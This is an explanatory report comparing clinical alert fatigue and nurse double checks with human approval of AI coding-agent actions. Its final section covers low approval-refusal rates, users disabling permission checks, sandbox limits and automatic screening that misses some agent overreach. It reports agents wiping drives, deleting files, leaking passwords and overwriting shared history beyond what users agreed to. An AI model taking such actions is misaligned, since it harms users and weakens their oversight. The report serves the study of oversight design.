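To test desensitisation, the researchers followed six new reminders over time. If clinicians had grown used to them, acceptance should have started high and then dropped. This happened with only the reminder about flu vaccination for older patients, probably because many patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

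The data therefore favour overload, but not decisively. Six reminders are few, and the clinicians were already receiving about 5,000 alerts a year, so they may have become desensitised to all alerts before the new ones arrived. The study also compared clinicians with one another instead of changing the number of alerts each one received. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were almost twice as likely to accept reminders, which does not fit overload well. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured difference between the patients explains this. They also cite a study that supports desensitisation, in which the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

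A third possibility is that clinicians learn how often alerts are right and act on them about that often, which psychologists call probability matching. In the example above, a doctor who did this would act on about 8% of warnings. Overriding alerts would then be a sensible response to poor information rather than a sign of tiredness, but the doctor would still override serious warnings, because they would judge each warning by how often the others were right.

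Override rates cannot distinguish between these explanations. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, February 2026), 20 junior doctors in Australia described several different experiences as alert fatigue. Sometimes they didn't notice an alert, sometimes they used a mental shortcut to deal with it, and sometimes they found it took too much effort to understand. The first two made them fear missing something important, while the third mainly caused frustration and lost time. Override rates don't capture the third experience if the doctor then follows the alert.

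### A warning that was hard to ignore

If clinicians ignore weak warnings, a hospital can make the warnings harder to dismiss. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried this in a trial that Penn Medicine describes. They tested a warning about combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking both makes bleeding much more likely, and Strom called this one of the very few drug interactions shown to matter.

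A hard stop blocks an order completely. The trial used a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to this alert or to the hospitals' usual procedure, which relied on pharmacists. Clinicians gave the desired response, not reordering the drug within ten minutes, after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the nearly hard stop and 20 of 148 (13.5%) with the usual procedure.

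The trial began in August 2006, and the ethics board stopped it early, after about six months, because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. Two waited for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. None were harmed. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the new alert was so sure to work that withholding it from the other clinicians would be unethical.

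At the usual rate, clinicians would have given the desired response to about 26 of the 194 alerts. The nearly hard stop therefore led them to drop about 85 more orders, but it also caused four known delays. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled and how dangerous the delays could have been. The main measure cannot settle this because it counted a dropped order as a success even if the patient needed the drug, which would be called a disruption in the terms used for checks on agents.

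### Alerts for failing kidneys

The best evidence on how alerts affect patients' health comes from alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The condition affects about 15% of hospital patients, causes no obvious symptoms at first and often goes unrecorded. A blood test can reveal it, so an automatic alert seems likely to help.

In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested an alert at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. They randomly assigned 6,030 patients with the condition to an alert group or to usual care. In the alert group, the alert appeared whenever a clinician who could change the patient's orders opened the record. It reported the condition and linked to a list of suitable tests. If the clinician agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the alert stopped appearing for 48 hours, but only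 for that clinician. A typical patient's alerts reached seven people.

The alert had small effects on care. Clinicians recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients in the alert group and 63% in the usual-care group, and ordered an intravenous drip for 38.4% and 34.8%, respectively. The alert had no overall effect on health. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group had got worse, started dialysis or died.

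### Deaths in two smaller hospitals

The results were not the same everywhere. The trial included four teaching hospitals and two non-teaching ones.

| Hospitals | Deaths with alert | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |
| Two non-teaching | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) |

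There are good reasons to take the difference in the non-teaching hospitals seriously. If the alert had no effect there, a gap that large would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000. Before the alerts began at the two hospitals where the harm appeared, the researchers had already decided to compare hospitals. The usual-care group's death rate of 8.6% matched the rate at the same hospitals two years before the trial, so that group was not unusually lucky. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the estimated increase in the risk of death was still 58%, down from 82%.

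However, the researchers divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Someone who compares enough groups will find a striking difference by chance, and the broader test for differences in deaths across all six hospitals was borderline, with a p-value of 0.05. The result is based on 92 deaths. The alert was associated with slightly fewer deaths in the teaching hospitals. Unless it prevented deaths in teaching hospitals and caused them in non-teaching hospitals, chance probably explains at least part of both differences.

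The researchers could not explain the deaths by extra fluids, particular drugs, the type of clinician who received the alert or the number of other alerts. They speculate that the alert may have distracted staff from more important work or pushed them to do something unnecessary, perhaps out of fear of legal trouble, and that larger hospitals may have had other safeguards against the resulting errors.

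Wilson and colleagues call the finding "hypothesis generating" and think it is too early to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status. Yet they also write that the assumption of minimal risk, which had allowed them to enrol patients without consent, "proved incorrect". "Hypothesis generating" fits the evidence better. The deaths are a strong reason to monitor patients for harm when a hospital introduces an alert, but they don't reliably show how much harm an alert does. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes an earlier trial of a kidney alert that found no difference in outcomes among 2,393 patients at the University of Pennsylvania.

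### Alerts that come with advice

One weakness of the 2021 alert was that it flagged a problem without advice on what to do for that patient. Two later trials added advice. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, limited the alert to patients taking drugs that might harm the kidneys: anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain blood pressure drugs, and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, sent phone messages to doctors at a hospital in Nanjing, China, with the same general advice for every patient. They sent at most three messages per patient to prevent alert fatigue.

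| Trial | Patients | Change in care (alert vs usual care) | Outcome (alert vs usual care) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, diagnosis only | 6,030 | Drip ordered: 38.4% vs 34.8% | Worse, dialysis or death: 21.3% vs 20.9% |
| 2023, specific drugs | 5,060 | Drug stopped within a day: 61.1% vs 55.9% | Worse, dialysis or death: 23.1% vs 25.3% |
| 2024, general advice | 2,208 | New intravenous fluids: 82.6% vs 61.8% | Death within 28 days: 35.6% vs 34.0% |

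The Nanjing messages changed care the most. Doctors ordered far more urine tests, recorded the diagnosis almost twice as often and halved the use of anti-inflammatory painkillers. But the messages did not improve kidney function or reduce deaths or dialysis, so a hospital that judged the system by how often doctors followed its advice would have greatly overestimated its benefit.

The 2023 trial had the most promising result. Among patients on proton pump inhibitors, a subgroup the researchers had planned to examine, 27% of the alert group had a bad outcome, compared with 31% of the others. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Stopping the drug accounted for only about a tenth of the apparent benefit, so either the alert helped in some other way or much of the difference was chance.

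The alert made little difference for anti-inflammatory painkillers, which guidelines most clearly recommend stopping. Doctors stopped them for 82% of patients with the alert and 79% without it. An alert cannot add much when people already do the right thing, just as an instruction to verify adds little for an agent that already tests its work.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies, including these three trials, with 41,837 patients in total. Alerts did not clearly reduce deaths, and the evidence made even a 10% reduction unlikely. Patients in the alert groups were 9% less likely to progress to a more severe stage of kidney injury, and 15% less likely in studies where the alert came with advice on care. Patients in the alert groups were also 16% more likely to receive dialysis, which could mean that doctors recognised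 serious cases sooner or treated some patients unnecessarily.

Only six of the 13 studies were randomised, and their results for progression differed significantly from those of the other studies. Chen and colleagues rate their confidence in the findings as moderate for progression and very low for dialysis. The case for adding advice to alerts is therefore reasonable but unproven.

### Removing alerts and ranking the rest

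Hospitals can reduce alerts by removing those that rarely help. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts. The base-rate example shows why the improvement was modest. If the software in that example flagged 5% of safe orders instead of 10%, half the false alarms would disappear, but 85% of the remaining warnings would be false. For half of the warnings to be right, the software would have to flag fewer than one in 100 safe orders.

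Better use of the patient's record could remove many more alerts. Masud and colleagues found that 70% of the allergy alerts in Alabama were for a drug the patient had received before, and they suggest that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of all allergy alerts. The lower figure is safer because it includes only alerts for patients who had received the drug after the allergy was recorded. In the other 18%, the patient had received the drug only before then, and in some of those cases the earlier dose may have caused the reaction that led to the record.

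Even receiving a drug after the allergy was recorded does not prove that the patient tolerated it, since the researchers checked whether patients received the drug but not what happened next. The clinicians' decisions don't settle the question either, because the Alabama clinicians seem to have dismissed almost every alert. They overrode 98.9% of alerts for drugs the patient had received before and 98.8% of the others. By contrast, in an earlier study of outpatients, *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, clinicians were far less likely to accept an interaction alert if the patient had already taken the drug.

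Another approach is to rank alerts by severity. AHRQ relays advice that only severe warnings should interrupt clinicians and that others should appear less intrusively. It also recommends using test results to narrow the rules, for example by warning about drugs that can damage the kidneys only when the patient is at high risk. A programme in the US Veterans Affairs system that combined such measures with training for doctors reduced alerts by a small but meaningful amount.

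Ranking alerts by severity works only if clinicians can trust the highest rank. At the hospital in van der Sijs's thesis where doctors overrode few alerts for serious overdoses, they overrode 53% of those for minor ones, so they seem to have taken the ranking into account. For drug interactions, they overrode 85% of the serious alerts and 93% of the minor ones. In a primary care study, doctors overrode 89% of the most serious interaction alerts and 85% of the least serious. PSNet's *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011) summarises a study in which more than 70% of overrides were of interactions that the system classed as critical. If software puts that many warnings in its top category, doctors can learn little from the label.

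Some alerts would be more useful to someone other than the prescriber. Van der Sijs suggests sending less urgent warnings to a pharmacist, who can check them once a day and contact the doctor when necessary, and sending nurses the warnings about how to give a drug. After Strom's trial, the Pennsylvania hospitals used a similar arrangement for the combination he had studied. When a prescriber ordered both drugs, a pharmacist called and could discuss whether the patient needed them. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, in some cases for good reasons, such as treating HIV.

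## Do interruptions and mandatory double checks make clinical work less safe?

Interruptions probably cause some errors in clinical work, mainly in tasks where a nurse must keep track of several steps or of time. Little evidence shows that mandatory double checks directly harm patients or that they prevent errors. The checks take up a lot of nurses' time, and the second nurse often knows the expected answer before checking.

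### How an interruption causes an error

To start a new chemotherapy drug, a nurse hangs the bag, closes the clamp on the previous drug's tube, opens the clamp on the new drug's tube, programs the pump and starts it. If a colleague asks a question halfway through, the nurse has to remember afterwards that the task is unfinished and work out which step comes next. The nurse may skip a clamp, enter the wrong rate or forget to start the pump.

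Some tasks are easier to resume after an interruption than others. A nurse can see whether a clamp is open, but can't tell from a half-empty syringe how long ago a slow injection began. An interrupted language model has an advantage because its earlier steps remain in the text it continues from.

### Errors on hospital wards

In *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Woods and colleagues (2010) looked for a link between interruptions and errors by observing 98 nurses as they gave 4,271 medications to 720 patients on six wards of two Sydney teaching hospitals. They counted procedural failures, such as poor sterile technique, and clinical errors, such as a wrong dose.

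Each interruption was associated with 12.1% more procedural failures and 12.7% more clinical errors. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four. Experienced nurses were no less likely to make clinical errors. The next table gives the share of administrations with at least one failure or error. The last row is calculated from the study's totals.

| Interruptions | Procedural failure | Clinical error |
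|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 25.3% |
| Three | 84.6% | 38.9% |
| One or more | 78.6% | 24.7% |

Overall, interrupted administrations were no more likely to include a clinical error than uninterrupted ones. The raw error rate rose only with multiple interruptions, and only about 175 administrations had three. The evidence on procedural failures is more consistent.

Even a clear association wouldn't show that interruptions cause errors. A complicated infusion takes more time and more steps to prepare than a tablet, so both interruptions and errors are more likely. A short-staffed ward may also have more of both. An error can also cause an interruption, if a colleague notices it and speaks up. The link with clinical errors held regardless of hospital or nurse characteristics, but that doesn't rule out these explanations.

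The problem is worse in studies that make no adjustments. Raja, Badil and colleagues (2019), in *Association of medication administration errors with interruption among nurses*, found that 91% of interrupted nurses in Karachi made errors, compared with 62% of the others. The study compared nurses rather than individual doses, so a nurse who gave more drugs had more chances both to be interrupted and to make an error.

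### A chemotherapy unit with actors

An experiment can avoid these problems by interrupting nurses on purpose. Prakash, Koczmara and colleagues (2014), in *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, recreated a Toronto chemotherapy unit with manikins, coloured water in place of drugs, and actors as patients, relatives and colleagues. Eighteen nurses did seven tasks both with and without interruptions. In five, they had to notice a planted error, such as a syringe that was 5 ml short, and in the other two they had to give a drug correctly.

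About two months later, a second group of 19 nurses did equivalent tasks with the same interruptions, but with several aids and 30 minutes of training in how to use them. The table shows the share of nurses who failed each task.

| Task | Not interrupted | Interrupted | Interrupted, with aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the drug's name | 17% | 33% | 21% |
| Check the dose | 22% | 22% | 5% |
| Check the volume in a syringe | 50% | 89% | 58% |
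| Check the volume set on a portable pump | 56% | 94% | 58% |
| Check the patient's identity | 39% | 33% | 32% |
| Give a slow injection by hand | 44% | 89% | 32% |
| Program a pump and start it | 0% | 39% | 5% |

Interruptions clearly increased failures in four tasks: the two volume checks, the injection and the pump. The kind of task seems to have mattered more than the number of interruptions, since a single request from a relative disrupted the syringe check while four interruptions made no difference to the dose check. Prakash and colleagues suggest that nurses may be more vigilant about names and doses than about other details.

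The aids clearly reduced failures in the same four tasks. For the injection, a timer on the drip stand showed the remaining time as a shrinking area of colour. For the volume checks, nurses worked in a quiet booth, and a redesigned ordering screen showed which items they had already verified. Signs on the pump reminded them to check its settings, clamps and tubes.

The aids probably helped nurses keep their place or find it again. They can't have worked by reducing interruptions, because the actors interrupted the second group just as often as the first. With the timer, interrupted nurses failed less often than the first group did without interruptions, which suggests that the timer also helped with the task itself.

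Nurses read the patient's details aloud 74% of the time, but this did not improve the identity check. The groups were small, and the researchers tested most of the aids in combination, so they couldn't tell which ones worked. Some of the improvement may also have come from the training.

### A vest that says "Do not interrupt"

A simpler approach is to ask everyone not to interrupt nurses. Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues (2021) tested this in four French hospitals in *Effectiveness of a ‘do not interrupt’ vest intervention to reduce medication errors*. They randomly assigned 14 units to use blue vests with a do-not-interrupt request on the back and 15 to carry on as usual. Posters in the vest units explained the rule to patients and relatives. The table shows the share of doses with at least one error or interruption.

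| | Before the trial period | During the trial period |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, vest units | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| Errors, other units | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Interruptions, vest units | 13.4% | 15.0% |
| Interruptions, other units | 23.8% | 20.8% |

The vests had no clear effect on errors or interruptions. The vest units had fewer interruptions during the trial, but they already had far fewer before anyone wore a vest. They also started with fewer errors than the other units and ended with slightly more, a change that could be due to chance. The p-value for errors is 0.192 in the paper's abstract and 0.355 in its results, and neither is close to significance.

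Because interruptions did not fall, the trial can't show whether reducing them would prevent errors. In a rough comparison within the trial period, nurses made errors with 6.9% of interrupted doses and 6.5% of uninterrupted ones. Berdot and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a 45% drop in errors, the drop an earlier study had found with barcode scanning, so they could have missed a small benefit.

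Vests may work better elsewhere. Berdot and colleagues describe an earlier randomised trial in which the share of administrations that were interrupted fell from 56% to 38% with vests and from 59% to 57% without them. That trial did not measure errors. In the French hospitals, nurses wore the vests for 90% of the observed doses. Of the 29 nurses who answered a survey, more than half thought the vest wasn't useful, and eight thought it led to more interruptions.

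### Interruptions that protect patients

A rule against interruptions can also block useful ones. The French posters told people to interrupt only if they urgently needed the nurse, but a patient may not know what counts as urgent. In a study cited by Berdot and colleagues, surgical patients said similar vests discouraged them from telling nurses about urgent matters.

An interruption is worth the risk when it gives the nurse urgent information that should change what they do. If a patient says another nurse has already given them the tablet, the nurse needs to hear it before giving a second one. A relative's question about visiting hours can wait until the nurse has finished programming the pump. Someone else's emergency may also justify an interruption, even though interrupting puts the current task at risk.

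The booth in the Toronto experiment had transparent walls, so nurses could see their patients and reach them in an emergency, while signs discouraged passers-by from interrupting.

A mandatory double check also adds interruptions, because a nurse has to find a colleague and take them away from other work. French guidance does not recommend double checks during medication rounds in adult hospitals, and Berdot and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why they saw fewer interruptions than earlier researchers had.

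### When the second nurse already knows the answer

In a double check, two nurses verify the same details before a patient receives a drug. The check is independent if the second nurse reads the order, works out the dose and inspects the drug without hearing what the first nurse found. It is primed if the first nurse shares those findings, for example by asking the second to confirm a named drug and dose.

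Independence matters because the chance that both nurses miss an error is

chance that the first misses it × chance that the second misses it, given that the first did

If each nurse working alone would miss 10% of errors, two independent checks would together miss 1%. But if hearing the first nurse's answer leads the second to miss 80% of the errors the first missed, the two checks would together miss 8%, and the second would add little.

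In 2016, trained observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of those doses, but only 36 (1%) received one. Another 92.5% received a primed check, and the rest received an incomplete check or none. Checks were optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for one about a quarter of the time.

| | Errors per 100 doses, double-checked | Errors per 100 doses, not fully double-checked |
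|---|---|---|
| Check required | 72 | 71 |
| Check optional | 29 | 37 |

The rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and one dose could have several errors. After they adjusted for other differences, required checks were not clearly linked to errors. But only 231 of those doses lacked a full check, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible. Optional checks were associated with 29% lower odds of an error.

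Only seven of the 416 optional checks were independent, so independence can't explain their better result. The least experienced nurses chose to check most often, so nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure. An optional check would then resemble a triggered check on an AI agent. Optional checks applied to lower-risk medicines, such as creams and vitamins, and nurses who were multitasking asked for fewer checks. The researchers adjusted for multitasking, but checked doses may still have differed from the others in unmeasured ways.

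Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or about 133 hours a day across the hospital.

Primed checks often continue because they meet a formal requirement. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's units where two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine. Primed checks were a way to get both signatures when staff were short of time, and an auditor would see two signatures whether or not the check was primed. One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for an unchanged dose, saying "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

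### Does double-checking work when nurses do it properly?

There is too little good research to answer this with confidence. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 relevant studies and rated three as good. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

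The study that found no significant link was a small simulation, and its estimates still favoured double-checking. Researchers randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to give a simulated patient either a drug that required a double check or one that did not. Nurses noticed a planted dose error in 33% of the double-check pairs and 9% of the others. All the double-check pairs noticed a wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others. However, the two groups handled different drugs, which could account for some of the difference. Independent checks caught both kinds of error more often than primed ones. In some pairs, the second nurse wrongly reassured a colleague who had suspected a problem.

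A much larger trial from 1992 suggests that double checking may have only a small benefit for routine medicines. Nurses on three wards for older patients gave about 129,000 doses. There were 2.1 recorded errors per 1,000 doses when two nurses checked and 3.0 when one did, a difference of about one error for every 1,160 doses. The trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, so it probably missed many errors.

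The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which advises hospitals on preventing drug errors, replied to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*. It agreed that high-quality studies were lacking but defended the selective use of independent checks. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend requiring independent checks in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them. Their review of 14 studies found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse made it harder to follow double-checking rules.

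*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found more frequent error reports in units that double-checked selectively, but selective checking may not be the cause. Of the 34 units where a second nurse checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs, which are especially dangerous if misused, 24 reported five or more errors a year. So did 8 of the 30 units that checked every drug and 9 of the 24 that had no double check. If fewer checks led to more errors, the units with no double check should have reported the most. Units with frequent errors, or with better reporting, may have introduced selective checks in response.

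## What happens when people must approve an agent's every action?

People who have to approve each of an agent's actions approve nearly all of them. When Anthropic slipped a dangerous command into the approval prompts of 1,053 testers, 86% approved it. Many users also switch the prompts off. Like clinicians with drug alerts, they get many requests, few of which matter. Developers have started to replace most of these requests with automatic limits and screening.

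### What an approval prompt shows

When a coding agent wants to edit a file or run a command, its model writes a request and the software around the model carries it out. An approval prompt makes the software wait until the user answers. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session (OpenAI, 2026). In April 2026, Wang, Li and Tian found some form of approval prompt in 15 of 21 agent products (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, 2026).

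Coding agents differ in how often they ask for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code by default asked before every file change and command, so a user couldn't start a large task and walk away. Codex lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area where commands can reach only certain files and usually not the internet, and asks before the agent acts outside it.

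The approval prompt usually shows the command, but users may learn little from it about what the command will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file outside its project folder. The prompt contained a dense script that checked for the file, made the change and searched for the result. It also included an option to turn off future prompts for the editing command. It did not show the line before and after the change.

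A reviewer can read a short command with full attention and still not see the danger in it. For example, "cargo build", which builds a program written in the language Rust, looks routine, but if the program depends on a malicious component, running the command can let that component read the user's private login keys.

### How often people approve

Users accept 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%.

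Even a perfect reviewer would approve most requests, because most are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look at plans more closely. That may be true, but people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, and they have little reason to do that with a command that lists some files.

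A better test is whether people refuse a command they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic screening blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused six that the screening allowed.

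Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue, although people who click quickly may also have reached more prompts. The larger problem is that testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than someone whose own files are at stake. Anthropic also published these results to explain why it was making automatic screening the default. The rate for users at work may well be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher to make the prompts a dependable safeguard.

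### How people escape the prompts

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and about half the people who use it from the command line have written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which can do almost anything. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of rule among OpenAI's staff.

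Users seem to let agents act without asking more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code do this in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had probably stopped approving each step so they could watch the work as a whole and step in when it went wrong, which is not necessarily a worse kind of oversight.

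Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files or of flaws that would let them do so. The cases included wiped drives, deleted personal documents and leaked passwords. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt did not give enough information for a sound decision. A few reports had both problems.

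These counts can't show how risky it is to turn the prompts off, because people report disasters and not uneventful sessions. They also don't show that a prompt would have prevented the damage in the 80 cases, since people approve many dangerous commands when asked. The model's errors contributed to the incidents in 168 reports, and weaknesses in the surrounding software contributed to those in 218, so user review was often the last safeguard to fail.

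### A reviewer with a limited capacity

If attention runs out, asking about more actions could let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works out when this would happen, using a simulated reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews and then gets worse. Let C be that capacity and n the number of reviews so far. The chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action is

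max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 50 catches every dangerous action in the first 50 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, to 80% at the 60th and 20% at the 90th, where it stays.

Turan listed 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and labelled 42 as safe and 83 as needing approval or blocking. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. Actions that scored above a threshold went to the reviewer, and the others ran without review. A dangerous action could get through if its score was too low or if the reviewer was too tired to stop it. Turan tried every threshold and recorded the share of dangerous actions that got through.

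| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 50, the best policy sends 90 of the 125 actions to the reviewer and lets through about 18 of the 83 dangerous ones. Sending all 125 lets through about 32 dangerous actions.

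The gain from skipping some reviews depends on the risk scores. Even the exhausted reviewer stops a fifth of dangerous actions, while an unreviewed action always goes ahead, so reviewing everything would still be best if the skipped actions were chosen at random. Skipping low-scoring actions keeps the reviewer fresher for the rest, and it helps overall only because most of the skipped actions are safe.

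This is a simulation with no human reviewers, and its main result follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed. The action labels are one person's judgement. When a language model labelled the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately. The most relaxed reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the most cautious called 45 safe. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue, even after a break.

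Two of the assumptions differ greatly from ordinary use. The first is that about two-thirds of the actions on the list are dangerous, whereas real agents mostly propose harmless ones. With a realistic mix, safe actions would take up far more of the reviewer's capacity, which probably strengthens the case for selecting what to review, provided the scores are good. The second is that a fresh reviewer misses nothing. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on, so sending them fewer prompts would have solved only part of the problem.

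### Limits that need no answer

A sandbox makes many approval prompts unnecessary. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without asking anyone. The other 720 needed to go outside it, usually for something ordinary such as fetching a web page, and each would have interrupted the user.

A sandbox's boundary is hard to place well. Sandboxes contributed to 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. Some blocked legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, and the software then kept asking to run the command without the sandbox until users turned the sandbox off. Others contained the agent, but it deleted files inside them. OpenAI advises developers who get too many approval requests to adjust the boundary first, for example by adding one folder or allowing one exact test command.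 A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" would also stop those requests, but it would remove most of the protection.

Wang and colleagues point out that permissions also tend to grow. Each "always allow" lets the agent do more, and the products they examined had no systematic way to narrow its permissions.

### Letting another model screen the actions

Actions that cross the boundary still need review. In OpenAI's example, a second model reviewed the 720 requests, approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. It stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user faced three interruptions instead of 720.

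Claude Code's version sorts actions by how much harm they could do. The agent can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can usually reverse those edits. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to a screening model. It makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it would block. Anthropic tested the two steps on 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

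| | Harmless actions blocked | Cases of going too far missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| With the second look | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets through some actions that the quick decision had rightly stopped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but classified it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

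That mistake supports Wang and colleagues' argument that people must stay involved because only the user knows what the user meant. As further evidence, they noted that none of the 21 products relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. Claude Code and Codex now both do this, so that evidence is out of date. Their first point still holds, because a better model can't recover an intention that the user never expressed.

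False alarms do little harm here because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and can usually find a safer way to continue. Sometimes it asks the user for permission instead. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic screening. People chose their own settings and worked on different things, so the screening may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic says that screening is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually examines every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

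### Approving the plan or the result

A person can also review an agent's plan before it starts work. The plan gives the reviewer more to judge than a single command, since it shows what the agent intends to do and why. However, it doesn't show what the agent actually does afterward. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

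Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that lets the user review the result instead. It holds back all of the agent's changes until the user has seen the whole set and accepts or discards it. The agent can also inspect the effects of each command and undo them. On 11 tasks with a hidden harmful side effect, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject it in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and needed fewer answers from the user. YoloFS still prompts the user before an agent reads sensitive files, such as those containing passwords, because reading can't be undone.

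With a single final review, the reviewer has to pay attention only once, but has to check the work carefully. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it contained an error that made an automatic test fail. In the remaining two, the code was wrong but passed the test, which participants had been told covered only basic functions.

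The participants fixed 28 of these 71 silent errors. They missed the other 43, and rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of those cases (79%). They checked the work beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 cases, for example by running an example or asking the agent to check its code.

Participants' checks often could not have revealed the error. One program was meant to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again showed nothing wrong, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error. In 35 cases, participants did produce evidence that revealed the error, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors and beginners 17%, but people with more experience with AI agents did no better than others.

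### How long a warning lasts

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came in the task right after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

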